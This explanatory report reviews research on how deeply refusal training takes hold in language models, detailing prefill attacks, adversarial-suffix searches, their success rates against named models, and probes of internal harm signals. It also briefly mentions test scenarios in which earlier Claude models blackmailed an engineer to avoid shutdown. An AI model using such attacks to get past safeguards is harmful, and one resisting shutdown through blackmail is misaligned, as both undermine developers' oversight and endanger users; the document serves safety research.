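# What Small Changes to a Language Model's Input Reveal About the Depth of Its Trained Values

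## How models are trained to refuse, and five meanings of "deep"

Large language models are the text-producing computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that release them train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions on breaking into someone's house. But a few added words, a string of seemingly random characters, or a change in the background instructions can lead a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Equally small changes can make a model refuse even when nobody has trained it to.

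Researchers often call such training "shallow", but the word covers several claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a language model generates text and how training changes the model.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one of them, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. In symbols, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training these models, writes it, the probability of a whole text is a product of such steps:

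$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. If a reply opens with "Unfortunately", that word is part of the input for the next token, just like the user's question. The model never revises a token, so one different word near the start can change the rest of the reply.

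### From base model to aligned model

In the first stage of training, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and adjust it only to give the actual next token a higher probability. This produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular habit of answering questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as if writing a quiz.

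Developers then turn the base model into an aligned model, one that tries to be helpful and refuses harmful requests. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which means more next-token prediction, but on example conversations, and scored only on the replies. Preference training comes next. Here the material is pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from these pairs to give each reply a score $r$, such that

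$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A two-point lead for reply A means an 88% chance that people prefer it. The developers then adjust the language model to produce replies that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Lambert points out a difference that matters for refusals. Fine-tuning on examples corrects the model token by token, while preference training evaluates the whole reply and also shows the model what to avoid.

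*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, describes a recent method for training refusals. After a round of fine-tuning, the model answered each harmful prompt three times, and once more under an instruction to refuse. When the model produced both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the study used the refusal as the chosen reply and the unsafe answer as the rejected one. The same data also included harmless prompts.

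Commercial developers give less detail, but they follow a similar order. Anthropic (2026) reports that it pretrained Claude Opus 5.5 and then used "substantial post-training" to align the model's behaviour with a document of values that the company calls a constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three ingredients of this post-training: documents that resemble ordinary training text and are consistent with the constitution, example answers to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement-learning tasks.

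This training gives a model dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as refusing harmful requests. In this report, a value is a disposition that follows a principle across many kinds of cases. A model can have the disposition to refuse without having the corresponding value if it has learned a pattern in the wording of the requests rather than a principle.

Researchers compare an aligned model with the base model it came from to see what training changed. This requires access to both models, which in practice means using open ones. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, used OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. OLMo 2 7B is small by current standards, with about seven billion adjustable parameters, and results from models this size may not carry over to the largest ones.

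### Where the instructions sit

A chatbot's model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, although the user sees separate messages. A fixed pattern of markers, called the chat template, shows where each message begins and ends. In Lambert's example, the sequence starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from a developer or operator and here tells the model to answer like a pirate. Next comes the user's message, which asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes its reply from there until it produces an end marker.

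So the operator's instructions, the user's question and the model's own words all reach the model in the same form. It treats them differently only because it learned in training what the markers mean. Anyone who controls the software can also write the first words of the reply, which researchers call a prefill, and let the model continue.

Some sensitivity to this surrounding text is intended, because a model that ignored its system prompt would be useless to most operators. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledges opposing political views, the model did so in 41.4% of cases with no system prompt and in 60.2% with the system prompt from the company's website, which asks for even-handedness. The changes that raise doubts about training are perturbations, which alter the input but leave the request itself the same.

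### Two measures

The standard way to compare an aligned model with its base model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Give both models the same text, and let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the probabilities that the aligned model and the base model assign to each possible next token $x$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose only two tokens can open the reply to a harmful request: "I", as in "I cannot", and "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If the aligned model gave them 0.55 and 0.45 and the base model gave them 0.5 each, the divergence would be about 0.005. If the models agreed exactly, it would be zero. The order of the models matters, since swapping them in the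 first case gives 1.36.

KL divergence is also used in training. Lambert explains that during reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so the model earns less reward the further it moves from the version it started from. They do this to keep the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well. The penalty also discourages changes beyond those needed to earn the reward.

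The other measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with under a given attack. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured it on 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, using another language model, GPT-4, to judge whether each reply was harmful.

Attack success rates are easy to misread. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reexamined a study that had reported a rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study used the best of 392 replies to each request for its own attack, but only one reply per request for the rival. If a model complies just once in a hundred tries, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time. Errors by the judge that scores the replies can also distort the rates. In an example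 that Chouldechova and colleagues constructed, two models each comply half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts compliance for one model and undercounts it for the other. Some test requests are labeled harmful but aren't, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of safety testing, lists what researchers must report before anyone can interpret a study's rate, including what counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, how many attempts are allowed, who judges, and which model version and system prompt were used. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

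### The puzzle

Training after the base-model stage can be a large effort. Lambert reports that one reinforcement-learning stage of an open model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, ran for four weeks on 200 processors. Yet adding an adversarial suffix, a short string found by automated search, can make an aligned model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Prefilling the first few words of the model's reply can do the same.

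Short additions to the input can also imitate training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave base models a system prompt and three example answers in the style of a polite assistant, without changing the models themselves. On 1,000 varied instructions, the strongest of these base models matched or beat versions that had gone through fine-tuning and preference training. The researchers also took replies by aligned models and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. For one pair of models, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that differed mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry". Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of training is largely superficial.

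The percentages are weaker evidence of shallow training than they seem. At each position, the base model was given the reply as the aligned model had written it so far. Once a reply has begun with an apology, a base model will continue it much as the aligned model would, but it might never have apologised on its own. Changing a few tokens can therefore change the entire reply. Lambert objects on other grounds, arguing that reinforcement learning can teach a base model long chains of reasoning that raise its scores on hard problems, which is more than a change of style. However, a model might gain real ability from training and still learn to refuse only superficially.

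Image classifiers showed this sort of fragility before language models did. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give a wrong label of their choosing. The changes they found were almost invisible, yet they made a well-known network label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples. Classifiers still labelled about half of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but targeted changes less than a tenth that size brought accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses that very simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, and researchers are still studying the problem, as in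 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Digit classifiers have this weakness even though they have no values, so when a small change flips a language model's behaviour, the cause may be something that learned systems have in common. The flip alone cannot show that the model's values are at fault.

### Five meanings of "deep"

People who call a trained disposition deep or shallow may mean any of these:

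1. Token depth: how far into a reply training still changes what the model writes. This is the sense Qi and colleagues had in mind when they found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, a finding that *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats as settled for current models. It is not a fixed limit, since the method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) strengthened the suppression of unsafe text well beyond the opening.
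2. Robustness to input changes: how large a perturbation it takes to flip the behaviour. For images one can measure the change in pixels. Text has no agreed ruler, because one added word may mean nothing or may reverse a sentence.
3. Spread inside the network: whether the behaviour rests on one small part of the model's internal activity, which a researcher could switch off, or on many parts at once.
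4. Persistence: how much further training it takes to remove the behaviour. Qi and colleagues needed very little. Six update steps on a set of 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.
5. Principle: whether the behaviour in new cases follows a principle or a surface pattern in the training examples.

Principle is closest to what people ordinarily mean by "values", and good behaviour on a test is weak evidence for it. Kutasov and colleagues used invented scenarios in which earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller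 set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as the largest set of near-copies of the test did. The model trained on those conversations also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, so two models can score alike on the tested cases and still behave differently in others.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze and Shen, 2025) tested whether models infer a user's values or just the style that accompanies them. It showed models the choices of a user who always preferred options that paired a certain value, such as avoiding harm, with a certain style, such as formal language. It then separated the value from the style, and the nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, less than chance. The test measures what a model infers about someone else's preferences, so it bears only indirectly on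 the model's own dispositions.

A model can be deep in one sense and shallow in another. It might recognise all sorts of harmful requests, even in unfamiliar wording and many languages, yet act on that recognition only in the first words of its reply. Its refusals would then be deep in the sense of following a principle, but shallow in token depth. Another model might break off a harmful answer a hundred tokens in, but only when the request resembled its training data. Prefill experiments bear directly on token depth, and adversarial-suffix experiments on robustness to input changes, but neither kind reveals much about whether a model that refuses is following a principle.

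## Experiments that force the opening words of a reply

Prefilling is the most direct test of token depth, because any resistance a model still shows after a forced opening must come from training that affected more than the opening words. In 2024 Qi and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind on two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, and introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for what they found. Both models are now old, but the details still matter because later studies borrowed the design and vocabulary.

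### Base models that begin with a refusal

Aligned models of that generation refused in almost the same words every time. On 330 harmful requests, the aligned Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test how much of the models' safety depended on these words, Qi and colleagues forced the base models to begin their replies with a refusal phrase. The table gives the share of replies that were harmful.

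| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without forced opening words, the aligned Llama gave no harmful replies and the aligned Gemma gave 2.1%. Forcing five words therefore closed nearly the whole gap for Llama, and for Gemma it worked slightly better than Google's safety training.

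The base models had already learned from ordinary text that someone who writes "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom goes on to provide what was requested. "I apologize" alone works less well, probably because it leaves more ways to continue.

So safety training has a shortcut. If it makes a refusal phrase very likely at the start of a reply, the habits of the base model will lead it to continue the refusal, and the finished model will get an excellent score on a standard safety test. Training may not take this shortcut, though, and the aligned models might have learned much more than an opening phrase.

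### Comparing the two models along a harmful answer

The second experiment looked for that extra learning. Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with its safety training undone, write harmful answers to the same 330 requests. They then gave each aligned model and its base model a request $x$ together with the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer $y$, and computed the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

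$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before position $k$, and $P$ and $Q$ are again the aligned and base models. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Before the answer starts, the aligned model assigns a high probability to a refusal, unlike the base model, but some way into the answer the two predict much the same next words.

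Some of this decline would probably appear after any kind of training, because the earlier words of a text narrow down what can come next, and different models then tend to agree more. But when Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama further on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, the divergence at later tokens became much higher. The low values in the original model therefore reflect how little safety training had changed the model's predictions at those positions.

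### A harmful opening

Qi and colleagues use a toy case to explain why ordinary testing misses this. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ everything after that. The probability that a model writes the whole answer is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training has pushed the first factor to 0 and left the second at 1. The product is 0, so a developer who sends the request will never see the harmful answer, but anyone who supplies the first token will get the rest of it every time.

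The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Take two models that each write a certain ten-token harmful answer about once in a thousand tries. Model A gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and then always finishes. Model B gives each of the ten tokens a probability of 0.5, and $0.5^{10}$ is also about 0.001. The two look the same on a standard test. If someone supplies the first token, A always finishes the answer, while B finishes it 0.2% of the time. With five tokens supplied, B still finishes it only 3% of the time. Model B has the kind of alignment that Qi and colleagues call deep.

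In the third experiment, they cut the harmful answers short after a set number of tokens, used each fragment as the opening of the aligned Llama's reply, and let the model continue. The attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Most of the increase in harmful replies comes from the first five tokens, as we would expect if alignment is shallow. But the rate levels off below 60%, whereas in the toy case it would jump straight to 100%. Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced something harmless about two times in five. Its safety training had some effect beyond the opening, but not enough to be reliable.

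A harmful opening can also come up by chance. Sampling settings control how often the model produces unlikely tokens, and varying them was enough to get harmful replies to 54.9% of the requests. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the same weakness, that little prevents a harmful reply once the model happens to skip the refusal phrase. This is weaker evidence than the prefill results because the settings affect every token in the reply, not only the first few.

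### Openings of up to 2,500 tokens

Forty tokens is about two sentences. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer openings, partly to find out whether models trained to recover from a bad start had learned to do so in general or only within a certain number of tokens.

The researchers needed long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with everything. Its answers to requests from four standard test sets averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers used the first part of each answer, from a few dozen tokens up to 2,500, as a prefill and had the model under test continue for another 50 tokens. They identified refusals by automatically searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot".

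With no prefill, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests in AdvBench, one of the test sets. With 25 prefilled tokens, the refusal rate dropped below 10% for many of them, including gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from the same year, resisted longer prefills, but its refusal rate still fell below 25% at 100 tokens. Extra training in breaking off harmful answers also helped models resist longer prefills, but not reliably. At 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 with this training refused only about half the time, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

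These numbers look worse than the 57% that Qi and colleagues found for Llama, perhaps partly because the two studies counted different things. The phrase search counts a reply as a failure if it drifts into harmless generalities without saying "I cannot", while a judge reading for harmful content would pass it. The search also misses any refusal that comes more than 50 tokens later. A refusal rate below 10% therefore doesn't mean that over 90% of the replies were harmful. Still, the drop in refusals is too large for these differences to fully explain.

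### Starting the reply again

Zhang and colleagues then found a simple way to bring the refusals back. In the middle of a harmful answer, they inserted the few marker tokens that the chat template uses to end the user's message and open the assistant's reply. They then let the model write up to 20 more tokens, without retraining it or deleting any of the harmful text.

On 500-token prefills, the ordinary nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time, depending on the test set, and between 79% and 94% of the time with the markers inserted. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose back above 95%. The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

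Whether the model refuses after the markers depends on what the text before them contains. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the markers into Gemma's answers to mathematics and programming problems, Gemma never refused. On a broad test of general knowledge, it refused 0.6% of the time.

The finding confirms that the trained disposition depends on position. These models learned to refuse at the start of a reply, and they refuse wherever the template marks a start, so their token depth is as small as it looked before. But the finding also shows that the model can still detect that the material is harmful after complying for 500 tokens, so the failure occurs between detecting the harm and acting on it.

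Zhang and colleagues used a linear probe to examine the first of these more closely. As a model processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers, which is its internal activity at that point. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and gives a yes or no depending on the total. If a classifier this simple can separate harmful from harmless text, the model's activity must already represent the distinction in a fairly plain form.

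The probe was trained on about 33,000 replies, a third of them harmful, with readings every 25 tokens up to a length of 500. It read the activity at the inserted markers and was right more than 99.5% of the time on replies outside its training data, across several families of models. Probes that read the most recent ordinary token of the reply did clearly worse. The marker probe also flagged nearly all the prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, five times the maximum length in training. It worked just as well on the DeepSeek model, in which the markers alone often failed to bring back a refusal.

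The probe may have achieved its accuracy partly by learning to spot one model's style. According to the study's description of its data, the harmful replies came from the fine-tuned GPT model, the prefills came from the same source, and the harmless replies came from other collections. Two other results suggest that style isn't the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Gemma 2 by altering the user's prompt, Gemma wrote the harmful text itself, and checking its replies with the probe cut the attacks' success rate from over 50% to 2%. On a set of harmless questions written to sound dangerous, the probe raised a false alarm only 0.4% of the time.

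### Does the model use what it registers?

A probe can detect information that doesn't affect what a model does. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, therefore tried changing the model's internal activity as well as reading it, mostly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Starting its replies with a short, agreeable opening reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. In two larger models, refusals fell from 98% to 24% with seven billion parameters and from 100% to 15% with fourteen billion.

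Kwon's probe read the activity at the last token of the user's request and gave each request a harm score between 0 and 1. Requests that the model complied with after the forced opening averaged 0.975. Harmful requests that it refused without a forced opening averaged 0.966, and harmless ones averaged 0.055. As Kwon points out, the forced opening couldn't have lowered these scores, because the model processes the request before the reply. The scores do show that the model strongly represented the harm before it replied, so a failure to detect the harm doesn't explain why it complied.

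That holds for requests phrased like the ones Kwon trained the probe on. Harmful requests from a different collection averaged only 0.49. Zhang and colleagues used a more varied set of conversations. They likewise found that, in a Llama model, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to separate at the end of the request and much easier to separate further into the reply.

Kwon then added more of the direction in the model's activity that the probe used to detect harm, while the model was writing its reply under the forced opening. Refusals rose from at most 7% to 48%. Random directions of the same strength raised them to 14% on average, so disturbing the model in any direction explains some of the increase, but not most of it. The harm signal can affect refusal, at least when it is artificially strengthened.

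The effect depends on where in the reply the direction is added. In a separate run, adding it over the first half of the reply, which covered the forced words and roughly the next seven tokens, restored 42% of refusals, as much as adding it everywhere. Adding it to the second half restored 6%, even at double strength, and adding it to a single token at the start restored 9%. In this model, then, a short stretch of early tokens, rather than a single one, determines whether the reply is a refusal, and the outcome is hard to change after that.

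### The pull of consistent text

All of these experiments are hard to interpret because the model didn't choose the words it had to continue. In ordinary use, the aligned Llama would have begun with "I cannot" almost every time, and prefilling doesn't measure how often a model would begin a harmful reply by itself. Refusing after a prefill also requires the model to go against what pretraining teaches most thoroughly, which is to continue a text in keeping with how it began. In a base model's training text, instructions that reach a second step nearly always have a third.

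A model may go along with a forced opening because its safety training is weak, or because it has a very strong tendency to continue in line with the preceding text. Several of Kwon's tests help to distinguish these explanations, and the results mostly support the second.

In one of them, Kwon gave the model the same harmful requests but forced it to begin by promising a poem. The model never produced harmful instructions, compared with 47% of the time under the usual opening. It hardly ever refused either, and instead continued from the forced opening with a harmless reply.

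In a language model, the computation at each token draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. In another test, Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from drawing on the forced words, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When Kwon instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the input, the refusal rate was 1%.

Taken alone, this could mean that the forced words had been suppressing a safety mechanism and that blocking them released it. Kwon checked by repeating the test on the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training. There the block reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the comparison block left it at 64%. A larger base model gave nearly the same result. The forced opening works mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue text, and it is effective on models with and without safety training.

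Safety training still had an effect. When the block took probability away from the harmful continuation, the aligned model moved about eight times as much of it to refusal words as the base model did. With a weaker version of the forced opening, Kwon found that the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. It was more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores, although the link was moderate and the sample small. The forced opening seems to compete with the model's tendency to refuse. It usually prevails, but the model sometimes refuses when a request is very harmful.

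Watching a model finish a sentence it didn't start reveals rather little about whether it has a principle against helping with burglary. It does show that a strong habit from pretraining can override the refusal. This matters to anyone relying on the refusal, because random sampling or a cleverly altered prompt can also produce a compliant first sentence.

### What newer models do

Anyone who downloads an open model can prefill its replies, and recent open models remain vulnerable to this. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that openings of 5 to 25 tokens had an average attack success rate of 49.6% across five open models, and that its training method reduced the rate to 21.7%. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested many kinds of opening on six recent open models. The three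 most effective kinds each succeeded about 70% of the time on average. Others worked well on one model and poorly on the rest, so a low success rate for a single opening is weak evidence that a model resists prefills.

When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer decides whether customers may prefill its replies. In 2024 Anthropic let customers use prefilling to steer Claude, which Qi and colleagues noted with some concern. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from some models. In a June 2026 post on a Google developer forum, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a user complained of repeatedly getting the error message "This model does not support assistant message prefill."

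Customers can still send a model a conversation in which they have rewritten its earlier replies, but Anthropic limits this too on newer Claude models. These models usually reason before answering, and the customer's software receives the reasoning in encrypted blocks that it sends back with the next message. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the system checks whether anything before such a block has changed and, for newer accounts, rejects the request if it has. According to its *Release notes*, the check applies to every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic explains on its support pages that customers can choose to drop the affected blocks, so a request with rewritten replies can still go through, but without the old reasoning.

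As a result, outsiders can no longer run Qi and colleagues' experiment on some of the most capable models, and much of the evidence comes from developers and from testers with special access. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the testing report that accompanies the model, describes it as "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 was also more likely to continue harmful actions that the prefilled text showed it taking on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the same in its own tests. Anthropic considered the behaviour neither entirely new nor actively dangerous.

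On broad measures of safety and alignment, however, Mythos 5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models. Similarly, Anthropic found the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but slightly worse at resisting prefills. If resistance to prefills were a good measure of how well a model's values had taken hold overall, one would expect it to improve along with the broader alignment measures, but in these models it did not.

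### Models that notice the edit

Another complication is that some newer models can detect that the words aren't theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave several models transcripts in which the assistant had already done something seriously wrong, let them continue the transcripts, and then asked whether they had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of them.

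Developers use such transcripts to test whether a model will continue bad behaviour once it has begun. A model that stops because it has spotted the edit would pass, but it might still continue bad behaviour it had really started. However, the 88% doesn't prove that Opus 4.5 can spot edits. Wang and colleagues had no examples of the model genuinely behaving this badly, so they couldn't check whether it would disown those too. In another of their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the coding transcripts it saw, including most of the successful ones it had written. In a third, Opus 4.5 seemed to rely partly on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the messages.

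Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment that avoided harmful content. They wrote about 1,500 questions on trivial preferences, such as choosing between independent and blockbuster video games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice as the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as an earlier reply. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference and whether, when asked afterwards, it said that someone had inserted the text.

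Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged unaltered text. When the insertion was in its reasoning, it returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time. Across models, noticing the insertion was almost unrelated to returning to the usual preference. When the start of the answer was forced, Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion but went along with it in 28% of cases, and changed course without recognising it in another 12%. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much better at noticing it but had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual preference. Models returned mainly because the inserted text disagreed with their usual choice.

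That is fairly encouraging for prefill tests, because it suggests that a model can recover from a forced opening without recognizing the test. But it also makes recovery weaker evidence of values, because Opus 4.5 will abandon an argument that someone else began for it and return to its own view even when the subject is which video games it prefers.

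## Experiments that search for short strings to switch refusal off or on

Most people who use a chatbot can't write the start of its reply, but they can add to their own message. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a program to search for additions that lead a model to open its reply by agreeing. These additions, called adversarial suffixes, were about twenty tokens long and mostly gibberish. Other researchers soon searched for strings that keep a model refusing. Comparing the two kinds of experiment helps researchers judge whether a short string brings out a disposition that training left in the model or creates a new one, which neither kind can settle alone.

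### Aiming at the opening words

Let $x$ be a harmful request, $s$ the suffix, and $y^*$ an opening that agrees to the request and repeats what it asks for. Zou and colleagues looked for a suffix that makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log P(y^* \mid x, s)$$

If the model has a 1% chance of opening with $y^*$, the loss is about 4.6. At 90% it is about 0.1.

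The formula doesn't include the harmful answer. Aiming at a complete answer would have limited the search to a single request and one of many possible wordings, and the researchers wanted a suffix that works on many requests. Aiming only at the first token has a different drawback, because a suffix can make "Sure" very likely by changing the subject, and the model then agrees to something harmless. Kwon later saw much the same when a forced opening promised a poem.

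A search for a suffix that gets the model to answer a harmful request can target just an agreeing opening if the model usually continues as it began. In the earlier example of a ten-token harmful answer, model A can refuse only at the first token, while model B has an even chance of stopping at every token. If a suffix raises the probability of the first token to 0.9 and changes nothing else, A writes the whole answer 90% of the time and B only about 0.2% of the time.

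A real suffix may well change more than that. It stays in the input while the model writes the entire reply, so it could make refusal less likely at every token, in which case it would work on model B too. If alignment is concentrated in the opening of the reply, we would expect such suffixes to succeed, as they do, but they could also succeed if it isn't.

Zou and colleagues ran the search on two open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained partly on ChatGPT's replies. When each of 100 harmful requests had its own suffix, Vicuna complied with 99 and Llama-2 with 56. They also searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 requests at once, then tested it on 100 new requests. Vicuna complied with 98% of these and Llama-2 with 84%. Because one suffix worked on so many requests, its effect can't depend much on what each request asks for, so it probably acts on something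 the model's refusals have in common.

### Transfer between models

The search needs access to a model's weights, which companies don't release for commercial models. Zou and colleagues therefore found suffixes using two similar open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then added them to 388 harmful requests and sent these to five commercial models.

| Model | Request alone | At least one suffix works |
|---|---|---|
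| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

The last column overstates how well any single suffix works, because it counts a success if any of four suffixes worked. The best of the short suffixes reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 by itself. But simply asking the model to begin with agreement reached only 5.7%, so the suffixes did more than ask for agreement.

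These models are long out of date, but the result changed how researchers thought about refusal training because it suggested that models from different companies share a weakness. Zou and colleagues offered a narrower explanation for part of the result: Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, so a suffix that works on Vicuna may also work on GPT-3.5 because the two models are similar. The very low figure for Claude 2 fits this explanation, but the much higher one for Claude 1 doesn't.

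In a larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined when suffixes transfer. They used Vicuna, Llama-2 and two newer small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Another language model judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

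Suffixes transferred unevenly across requests. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests, occasionally even when they failed on the request they were made for. Transfer was rare on Llama 3.2, where about 1.4% of request-suffix pairs succeeded in a smaller test with 20 requests. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 also worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. The success rate of a suffix selected for working widely, like the universal ones from 2023, is therefore a poor guide to how the average suffix performs.

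Ball and colleagues found that when a suffix made for one request was tried on another, the similarity in meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. In three of the four models, the best predictor was how far the suffix pushed the model's internal activity away from the refusal direction, a pattern of activity that is strong when the model refuses. This supports the idea that a suffix acts on refusal in general, largely regardless of the topic.

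### Suffixes against newer models

Later tests suggest that the original 2023 search, usually called GCG, has become less effective, though they don't show that refusal has become deeper. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it on three open models using requests from AdvBench. With GPT-4o judging the replies, it succeeded 62.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and only 4.0% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers instead counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the first two figures rose to 93.3% and 68.7%, so older results that used this measure are probably too high.

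Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size. But the three models come from different companies and were trained differently, and the search was small, trying roughly a thirteenth as many candidate strings as the 2023 search. The rate also varied by topic, rising to 12.3% for gpt-oss on requests for harmful computer code. The researchers suggest that the model's reasoning includes a check on whether the answer would be harmful, and that harm is harder to recognise in code.

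The 4.0% contrasts sharply with the prefill results for the same family of models, though the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues found that 25 prefilled tokens brought gpt-oss's refusals below 10%. It looks as if gpt-oss easily stops refusing once a harmful answer has begun, but a short search rarely finds a string that makes it begin one. If so, a model can be fairly robust to strings found this way and still have little token depth.

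Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found the search even less effective. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, they call it "ineffective for both models" they studied, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but give no figures. They then used suffixes from another method, which were made of more ordinary words.

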